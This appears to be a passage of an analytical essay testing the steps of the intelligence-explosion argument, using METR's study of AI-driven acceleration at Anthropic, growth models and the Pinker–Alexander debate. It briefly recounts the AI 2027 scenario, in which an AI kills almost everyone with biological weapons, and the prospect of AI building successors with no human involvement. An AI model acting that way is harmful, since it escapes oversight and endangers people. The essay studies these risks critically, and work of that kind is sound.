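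The main result comes from Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, which also draws on evidence it could not publish, judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

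Unreleased models account for part of the result. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April, and otherwise kept its old pace. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted that jump into almost three doublings of the time horizon, and a single jump of that size can steepen a trend line. But one jump no longer explains the trend when the newer models are included.

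METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI, but considers that share very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One candidate is rivalry between companies, which Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes as the biggest driver of progress in 2025.

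The estimate could be too high or too low. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. If the normal rate were 20% higher than METR's baseline, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to 1.6. The index also favours tasks that a computer can check, so it probably reflects programming better than the rest of a researcher's job. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes lagged behind the models' effects in the real world.

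The staff's own estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort, and because a gain for one employee is not an equal gain for the company when colleagues still have to review the work and experiments still have to run.

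None of this amounts to step 3. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that, in METR's view, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

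Outsiders can check very little of this. METR submitted about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the material was commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal, and says its own researchers and Anthropic's are both unsure how to interpret the data.

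There are still reasons to take that judgment seriously. METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A finding that contradicts the investigators' expectations is less likely to be a product of them. Most of the public measures that Epoch AI examined also accelerated, though from late 2024, a year before the date METR uses.

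### From lines of code to research

Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Its research did not go eight times as fast. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, worked out what the figure implies in a July note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. Kwa starts from a standard formula in economics for a product that needs two inputs:

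researcher's output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β)

"Everything else" covers thinking, writing, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. β is the share of working time spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes that β is one half and that AI doesn't help with the rest. Eight times as much code then multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

Research also needs computing power for experiments that test ideas. Kwa uses Greenblatt's estimate that research speed is researchers' output to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, an eightfold rise in code, which raises researchers' output by a factor of 2.83, speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77.

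The table applies the same two formulas to Anthropic's other quarters, to a corrected version of the eightfold figure, and to the increase in code that would double the speed of research.

| Code per contributor, compared with 2021–2024 | Researcher's output | Speed of research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 times (fourth quarter of 2025) | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 5.8 times (first quarter of 2026) | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
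| 8 times (second quarter of 2026) | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.4 times (the eightfold rise, corrected for wordier code) | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 12.4 times | 3.5 times | 2 times |

The obvious objection to the formula is that more code may be useless without more of a researcher's other work, and vice versa. Kwa tested this and found that it hardly changes the answer. If the objection were right, researchers would spend less time coding as AI made coding faster, and would put the hours saved into the other work. Code output could then have risen eightfold only if AI had made each hour of coding more than 20 times as productive. If code could instead substitute for the other work, researchers would spend most of their day coding, and a much smaller gain per hour would explain the same rise. In both cases, a researcher's overall output rises by a factor of roughly 2.8.

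Kwa is less sure that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, although the estimate is very rough. Dividing 8 by that factor gives the 4.4 in the table. People also ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of one project's statistics for a single check. In such cases, AI increases speed more than it increases the value of the work. METR (2026) included questions about the value of what people produced in its spring survey of AI tool users. Allowing for all this, Kwa estimates that AI multiplies a researcher's output by about 2.5, which corresponds to research about 1.7 times as fast.

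That is close to the share of Anthropic's acceleration that METR later credited to AI. The agreement is mildly reassuring because one figure is based on code and the other on benchmark scores, but it could be partly luck. Both exponents are educated guesses, and Kwa's figure describes the spring, several months before the end of METR's study. The formula also gives a second reason to doubt the Slack polls. If researchers produced 12 times as much, research would go 3.9 times as fast (12^0.55), well above even the threefold speedup that METR says would not surprise it.

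### Whether AI will take over the research

People who expect AI to take over soon can point to mathematics, which was supposed to demand the kind of originality that machines lacked. A few years ago language models struggled with school competition problems, and in November 2026 Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. AI research looks easier to automate in some respects, because much of it is programming, AI companies know the work well, and they have a strong incentive to train their models on it.

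One weakness of the comparison is that a computer can check a proof with little compute, whereas testing an idea for training a better model may take weeks on thousands of chips. A good score on a small test may not hold up at full scale. People had also already posed the Riemann hypothesis and agreed that it was important, whereas much of a research leader's job is to decide which questions deserve the chips.

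Anthropic sees the remaining gap in the same place. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, and that in engineering it can work out a method once somebody has supplied the goal, but that it remains far behind in choosing goals. Anthropic is therefore saying directly that step 2 does not yet hold, even though it has reason to be proud of its model. Even in engineering, results on work that can be checked automatically can overstate AI's ability. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed an automatic test.

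Forecasts for full automation differ by about five years. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extended Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating it by the end of that year. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) puts the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls this a reluctant view. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028. In February, Kwa published a deliberately simple model that put 99% automation at around 2032. That was nine months before METR reported its findings on Anthropic, and today's data would probably bring the date forward.

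Clark's forecast is also about what an AI could do, whereas step 3 requires companies to let it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, The Indian Express reports. Companies might therefore wait some time before letting a capable AI run a laboratory, although one that expects its rivals to go ahead has a strong reason not to wait.

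Ramez Naam is among those who think the loop is too weak to sustain itself, and in September he estimated that it was 5 to 10 times too weak. His estimates of the tasks that AI completes inside the companies, described in the previous section, suggest that benchmarks increasingly overstate what AI contributes to real work.

METR's study, which came out two months later, does not undermine the argument about benchmarks. Its central figure comes from well-specified tasks, where Naam expects AI to look best, and METR warns that the figure may exaggerate the real improvement. The findings do count against any suggestion that AI contributes almost nothing to research. If AI accounts for most of a doubling in pace, its help is already large and has grown quickly. But that does not refute the claim of a 5-to-10-fold shortfall. A laboratory could get a lasting boost from AI and then settle at a new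 steady speed. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much harder research becomes as it advances, which step 4 covers.

### Observed and expected acceleration

Anthropic's public statements have changed quickly. In April it described AI's effect on its overall pace as well short of a sustained doubling. Its August risk report described research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR reviewed both the public report and a private version and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

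Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI, which the company can meet by either observing or expecting the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it, based on her reading of the study and the policy. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

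METR's numbers are compatible with that wording. If AI accounts for about 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it has caused a little less than a doubling, though the range of uncertainty extends well to either side. A safety policy can reasonably be based on expectations, because a company that waits until the acceleration is clear in its data may have little time left to prepare.

For judging the six steps, though, Anthropic's filing is much weaker evidence than METR's study. METR compared two past periods, so its result would hold even if progress stopped. Anthropic's statement relies on a forecast that its models will keep improving, which is step 1. Anyone who raises their estimate because the trend is likely to continue, and then raises it again because Anthropic expects dramatic acceleration, is counting some of the same evidence twice.

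## Testing whether self-improvement would keep accelerating

Nobody has seen step 4 or step 5 happen, because no company has handed all its research over to AI. The case for both steps depends on a growth model borrowed from economics, and mostly on one number in that model.

### The standard model

Economists built the model to explain why keeping up the same rate of progress takes more and more researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, applied it to fully automated AI research. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic. The model has two quantities, the quality of AI software, *A*, and research effort, *E*:

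rate of change of *A* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

The exponent λ sets how much extra researchers help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. (METR and Kwa use the letter β for unrelated things.) Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the top of the fraction by 2^λ and the bottom by 2^β, so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β.

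The ratio *r* = λ ÷ β, which economists call the returns to research, therefore determines the outcome. It is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Growth is hyperbolic if *r* is above 1 and exponential if *r* is exactly 1. If *r* is below 1, each doubling of software quality takes longer than the one before.

Chan and colleagues' central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which make *r* about 1.39. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2.64 ÷ 2.01, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 0.763 times as long. For the starting pace, they use an estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. Because the pace picks up during the first doubling, that doubling takes only 3.94 months, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated.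 The second takes 3.01 months and the third 2.30. The infinite series adds up to 3.94 ÷ (1 − 0.763), which is 16.65 months before rounding. (Chan and colleagues let the first doubling itself take 4.5 months, which gives 19 months.)

If *r* is 0.8, with β unchanged and λ lowered to 0.81, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. Progress never stops, but the tenth doubling takes 17 months. The table shows how many months each number of doublings would take from the same starting pace.

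| Doublings of *A* | Total gain | *r* = 1.39 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2-fold | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 4-fold | 7.0 | 9 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 12.3 | 22.5 | 32.6 |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 15.5 | 45 | 98 |
| 20 | about 1,000,000-fold | 16.6 | 90 | 497 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | 16.65 | never | never |

In the first row, the three cases differ by less than a month. By the tenth doubling, one company has waited 15 months and another eight years.

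The table starts from today's pace, so it leaves out a possible jump when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading company's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies employ thousands. A higher starting pace would shorten every time in the table by the same factor but would not change which columns speed up.

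### What is known about *r*

The central values come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated *r* in three subfields of AI research in 2025. They compared growth in the number of people publishing in each subfield with improvement in its training efficiency. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The values 1.40 and 1.01 are averages across the three subfields. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values below 1, where the loop slows down.

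Li and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution to the first interval and got a 74% chance that *r* is above 1, which they offer as an illustration.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had similarly concluded in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both are also Chan's co-authors and the existing estimates for AI all measure progress by training efficiency.

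That measure may be the wrong one, because the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how cheap its models are to use. This is a different kind of efficiency, and nobody knows whether *r* is the same for both. Counting published authors is also crude, since the estimate will be too high or too low if a neighbouring field contributes ideas and its workforce grows at a different speed. Chan and colleagues also list reasons why *r* could be higher. Most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools, and a more capable AI may be worth more than a larger number of mediocre ones.

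The λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If the ratio *r* of 1.39 is right but λ is really 1, β is 0.72 and the series adds up to about 23 months instead of 17. If β is right and λ is really 1, *r* falls to 0.99 and the loop doesn't speed up. The first case is more plausible, because data on long-run growth determine *r* more precisely than either exponent. Still, such a high λ suggests that something besides researchers was driving progress, and the obvious candidate is computing power, which grew enormously over the same years.

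In July, economists and researchers including METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham asked whether AI already helps enough to keep progress accelerating with no growth in human staff, training computing power or other outside inputs. According to Chan and colleagues, it does not, but newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold. That is hard to reconcile with Ramez Naam's estimate in September that the self-improvement loop was 5 to 10 times too weak. Part of the gap comes from Naam's lower figures for what AI contributes to real work. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to know how companies divide their research budgets among people, experiments and AI labour, which the companies don't publish.

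### Whether scarce computing power caps the loop

The number of AI researchers could multiply within months, but the chips for their experiments come from factories that take years to build. The standard model leaves out this limit on experiments, so it may overestimate what extra researchers achieve.

As noted in the previous section, Greenblatt estimated that with a fixed stock of chips, research speed rises only as researchers' output to the power 0.55. As a rough indication of the possible effect, multiplying λ by 0.55 gives 0.77 and lowers *r* from 1.39 to 0.76. This assumes that the historical data credited researchers with gains that chips had helped to produce, and that both inputs grew at about the same rate.

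Better software could undo the effect. If it reduces the compute every experiment needs, a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments as *A* rises, and *r* returns to 1.39. So the dispute depends largely on how big an experiment has to be. If a test on a small model shows what will work on a large one, better software lets the same chips run more useful experiments. It doesn't if a test has to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest training run, because the same software improvements make the largest run effectively bigger too. In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated from limited data that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest runs.

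Researchers already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones, which supports the optimists. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains when computing power is plentiful and fairly small ones when it is scarce, so a laboratory that tested only at small scale might have passed it over. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. That seems right, and it is a good reason to put the chance that *r* exceeds 1 below the 74% estimated from the publication data.

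Progress could still be fast with an *r* below 1, because companies keep buying chips. More chips can also run more AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to *A* times computing power. In the standard model with *r* at 0.8, growth settles at a rate where software doubles four times for every doubling of computing power. If a company doubled its chips every year, its software would double every three months, compared with every 4.5 months today. Growth would be only exponential, so step 4 would fail, but AI could still become superintelligent.

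Work that AI cannot do could also slow the acceleration. If a small part of the research cannot be automated, *E* no longer keeps pace with *A*. By Anthropic's own count, AI completed 26% of the company's research work with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% in March. Davidson and colleagues found in 2026 that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could, in principle, still set off an explosion. But there is no evidence about which tasks AI will be unable to do.

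### Generation time

In the first column of the table, the twentieth doubling takes about 17 hours. A large training run can now take three months or more, which is longer than even the third doubling. The equation allows such short doublings because it includes no delay between making an improvement and using it to make the next one.

Ord examines what happens without that assumption. He calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time, by analogy with epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. A finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount, gives a finite total. Capability can therefore become infinite by a definite date only if infinitely many rounds happen before then, so the generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite.

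A singularity requires more than ever-shorter rounds of self-improvement. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years, the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on, grows without limit, so only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. There is no singularity even if each round multiplies capability by an astronomical factor. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 years instead, the total time is finite, at just over 100 years. Capability then becomes infinite by the end of that time even if the *n*th round adds only 1/*n*, because those gains also add up without limit. Ord proves that a singularity requires both a finite total time and gains that add up without limit.

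Yudkowsky's example of AIs that double their own computers' speed in 2 years, then 1, then ½ meets both conditions, because the generation time itself halves each round. (The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had published the same series in 1985.)

Suppose, though, that no round can take less than a month. The rounds then take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1½ months, and one month each after that. After four years, when Solomonoff's computers would be infinitely fast, these computers have doubled in speed six times and are 64 times as fast as at the start. But a year later they have doubled 18 times and are 262,144 times as fast.

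Ord thinks some floor of this kind is very likely. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those are only a small part of the system. Improving the main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's chips could take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that growth in an explosion would first speed up as AI drove generation times down towards machine speed, then continue at a very fast exponential rate, and finally level off at some ceiling. In the standard equation, faster-than-exponential growth always ends in a singularity, but it usually doesn't once the equation includes the time each loop takes.

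Li and colleagues found much the same when they added a fixed delay to the standard model. Any delay, however short, prevents the singularity in the model. When *r* is 1.39 and the delay is three months, the number of doublings completed so far eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

The result rules out a literal infinity, which Ord suspects nobody in the field expected. It weakens step 4 less, because each improvement can still bring the next one sooner until generation times reach their minimum. For step 5, the number of doublings matters more than whether the curve has a vertical asymptote. If every doubling from the third on took three months, a thousandfold gain would take about 31 months, compared with 15.5 in the standard model. Ord warns that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

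### From one date to a wide range

The figure of 16.65 months looks precise because progress in the model is perfectly smooth. In October, Li and colleagues kept the same equation but let improvements arrive at random, one at a time. Each improvement multiplies capability by a fixed factor, and the average wait for the next one shortens as capability grows. The threshold stays at *r* = 1, but the date becomes a range whose width depends on the size of each improvement.

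| Each improvement raises capability by | Average time to the singularity | Range from the 5th to the 95th percentile | Chance within a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost none |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% (a tenfold gain) | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

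Random variation in the wait for each improvement averages out less when progress comes in a few large improvements than in many small ones. If each improvement is a doubling, the first wait accounts for about a quarter of the average total, and it can easily be twice or half as long as expected. AI progress has sometimes come in large jumps, as when reasoning models and Claude Mythos Preview appeared. The lower rows may therefore be closer to reality than the smooth curve, although Li and colleagues stress that none of these figures is a forecast.

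All four rows also set *r* to exactly 1.39. In the model, a value barely above 1 still leads to a singularity, but at *r* = 1.01 it takes more than 50 years. When Li and colleagues spread *r* over the first of Ho and Whitfill's intervals and kept only the cases above 1, the median time to a singularity was 17.3 months, but 15% of cases took more than five years and 7% took more than ten. An argument for step 4 alone therefore cannot support a narrow range of dates.

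It would also take time to tell from the data whether self-improvement is accelerating. Li and colleagues considered an ideal observer who sees every improvement and must distinguish acceleration from steady growth with a 5% chance of error. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs nine, which take 17.3 months on average and leave less than two months before the singularity. If each improvement is 1%, the observer has far more data and can decide after 6.6 months, with about ten months left. Real observers would do worse because they see only test scores and model releases.

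### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) is the most developed philosophical criticism of these steps. Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence and that it makes sense to speak of a machine's general intelligence, but he disputes the assumption that growth would keep accelerating until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs many excellent reasons and should get a very low probability until someone supplies them. This burden is heavier for step 5 than for step 4, because one doubling that comes sooner than the last is enough to show acceleration, while superintelligence may take many such doublings in a row.

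His second reason is that ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. He adds that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from who works on it.

The standard model already accounts for falling research productivity, in β, and one of Thorstad's own examples shows that productivity can fall even when *r* is far above 1. He notes that the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Over that period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or some 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. That makes *r* about 5. If chips had done their own research, with effort rising in proportion to the number of transistors, progress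 would have sped up despite the falling productivity. The effort in that calculation includes spending on equipment, and *r* for researchers alone would be lower.

Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. This applies directly to a laboratory that automates everything except its longest training runs. Progress would continue, and a tenfold speed-up is large, but the acceleration would stop. His fourth reason, that limited resources and physical laws eventually slow every growth process, is certainly true at some level of capability, though defenders reply that this level may be very high.

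Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities that drive it, such as computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold from 1972 to 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

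Whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that a chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which sets the odds of winning. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds, and it is unclear which better describes chess programs' progress. This weakens Thorstad's evidence from chess and Go, because the linear trend may reflect the choice of scale more than the progress itself. It equally weakens any claim that an AI will be a thousand times as intelligent as a person, unless the speaker explains the units.

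### The arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad also examines the evidence that the best-known defenders of the singularity give for their growth assumptions. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by arguing that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to invent the computer while the average person invented nothing important.

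Thorstad has two objections. Turing worked at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so the example is little evidence about the hundredth round of self-improvement. It also conflates intelligence with the ability to design machines, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and far worse at designing computers. Both objections succeed against the example but leave the thesis open, and estimates of *r* now provide better evidence for something like it. However, those estimates also come from a single limited period, and Ord shows that such measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless the form of the equation is already known.

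In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied, divided by what he calls recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. In one of his models, intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. This curve requires recalcitrance to fall in inverse proportion to the AI's intelligence. He supports this assumption with Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip capacity, which he takes to have happened with roughly constant effort.

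Thorstad replies that effort rose 18-fold instead of staying constant, and that chip capacity is not intelligence. The first reply matters less than it seems to, because an 18-fold rise over 21 doublings of capacity means that the effort needed for each additional unit of capacity still fell steeply, as capacity to the power −0.8 instead of −1. Growth would still be hyperbolic if effort grew with capacity. The second reply is stronger, because Bostrom needs a law about intelligence and Moore's law is about transistors.

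### What would be growing, and how far

The same gap affects the standard model. Its *A* measures efficiency, so the equation describes a growing number of AI researchers for the same money, but they need not be more intelligent. Ord calls this a labour explosion. He regards it as a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more productive. But step 5 needs to establish that they would succeed. A million extra researchers might find a better design, or they might be like Vinge's very fast dog, which thinks faster without becoming more intelligent.

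Self-improvement could also hit limits well before the physical ones. Ord lists the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks with a given amount of computing power, and of what the available training data can teach. A limitation in the AI that starts the process could stall progress even earlier. Data is a particular worry in fields such as biology, where experiments give slower, noisier and more expensive feedback than tests of new code.

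An AI with an infinite time horizon on METR's measure might still fall short of superintelligence. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs between failures. If failures stop, that average becomes infinite, but the machine has only become perfectly reliable. Likewise, an AI with an infinite time horizon would always succeed at the kinds of tasks in METR's set, but it might still learn slowly or lack originality.

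Companies and governments could also choose to slow self-improvement. In Li and colleagues' version of the model, setting aside a fixed share of the AI workforce for safety research only delays the singularity. If the share rises to 47% by the time capability has grown tenfold and to 85% by the time it has grown a thousandfold, growth becomes exponential, with no singularity.

Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1, since computation has physical limits. Nobody has a good estimate of how many doublings would happen before then.

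## Getting from superhuman intelligence to unlimited power

Step 6 is the claim that superintelligence brings almost unlimited power. Many forecasts skip this step, going straight from how an AI could become far more intelligent than people to what it does to the world. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, at least spells out the consequences. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes its "race" ending, in which an AI called Consensus-1 gives people cures for most diseases and ends poverty. Consensus-1 then spends about three months covering the prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

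To do all that, the AI would have to solve most of medicine, build faster than any industry in history and defeat every army. Step 6 depends on how much of this would follow once a superintelligence exists.

### How intelligence could turn into power

The historical argument is that humans control the fate of many stronger animals because humans are more intelligent. *Limits to Learning* disputes that intelligence explains the difference. Crows, elephants, dolphins and apes have all reached similar limits of intelligence, and humans have gone far beyond them despite being genetically very close to other primates. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes this to accumulated culture, in which each generation inherits skills that no individual could have worked out, so on his view a lone genius is nearly helpless.

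Individual careers fit this picture too. According to *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a US president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government's authority, whatever the quality of the president's brain. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. But Britain had a great many people like Trevithick, and that helped it to build an empire. (It also had coal, capital and a navy, so the example cannot isolate the effect of intelligence.)

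A superintelligent AI would be more like Britain than like Trevithick, because a company that had one could run a great many copies, each working faster than a person and able to share what it learned with the others at once. Henrich's account therefore helps the case for step 6 as much as it hurts it, because AI systems already learn from much of what humanity has written down and could add to it far faster than people do. They would still lack skills that nobody has written down, and the authority that makes people obey a president.

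In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Sam Altman has gone further and described how intelligence converts into value. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes two of his claims. The intelligence of a model is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and its social and economic value grows super-exponentially as intelligence rises. If value grew only exponentially, the two claims together would give

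value = e^(*k* × ln(resources)) = resources^*k*

If *k* is 2, ten times the resources would bring a hundred times the value. "Super-exponential" means that value would eventually outgrow any fixed power of the resources.

Notes from the Circus objects that the claims only make sense if intelligence can be measured in equal units on a single scale, which nobody has established. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly argues that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless it has a linear ordering. This is a serious problem for Wang's "1,000 times". It matters less for Altman's claims, because combining them removes intelligence as a variable and leaves a measurable relation between resources and value. But value is not the same as power, since a very valuable machine can belong to someone else.

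### Pinker against Alexander

The first point in this autumn's best-known exchange about superintelligence was whether intelligence is a quantity at all. In September Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker refused in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates a spectator sport, and set out his arguments in writing. Alexander answered them in order.

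Pinker first rejects the idea that intelligence is a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals through dull and smart humans to AI and finally to an omniscient superintelligence. He adds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that its knowledge is limited to what it has learned from observation and experiment.

Alexander answers the first part by pointing to the record of GPT models. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point pass human intelligence. He cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores, across subjects as different as grammar and software engineering. He also recalls a joke paper from 2017,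 *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*. Although a cruise ship is larger than a person, the paper "proved" that no machine could be larger than a human, because size has many dimensions and some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat.

Alexander has the stronger case on this point. Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that language models would get much more intelligent, and each time they did. In 2022 the two were arguing about models that could not add one trophy to two. Alexander writes that by this autumn an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker has conceded that he underestimated language models, according to ITHome's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*.

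But the record bears on steps 1 and 2, and Alexander says his argument requires only that AI come to exceed human intelligence, which is a much weaker claim than step 6. A common factor in benchmark scores means that a model that improves on one test will probably improve on others. It doesn't show how much control over factories or governments good scores would bring. An AI could be more intelligent than any person and still be limited in what it can do.

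So Pinker and Alexander may disagree less than their tone suggests. Pinker attacks the idea of omniscience, which Alexander's argument does not require. In a discussion of *Against intelligence*, which argues that power has very little to do with intelligence, a critic likewise grants that superintelligence is not omnipotence and objects only to the word "very". *AI 2027*, however, depends on an AI that can beat all people combined, which is far more than exceeding them individually. The trend from GPT-3 to GPT-6 cannot establish that.

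### What thinking alone cannot find out

The second part of Pinker's argument is stronger because it applies however intelligent the AI is. In *Without a theory of intelligence*, Kelly (2026) credits much scientific progress to new instruments. Nobody reasoned their way to germ theory before the microscope made germs visible. Kelly expects AI to be another such instrument, which is a reason for optimism about science but also suggests that discoveries will depend on having something to observe.

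People who expect a lot from pure thought often cite Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, a 2008 story about how much a superior mind could infer from very little data. It suggests that such a mind, watching a webcam, might think of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. But Newton's theory fits the same three frames, and choosing between the two takes measurements that thinking can't replace.

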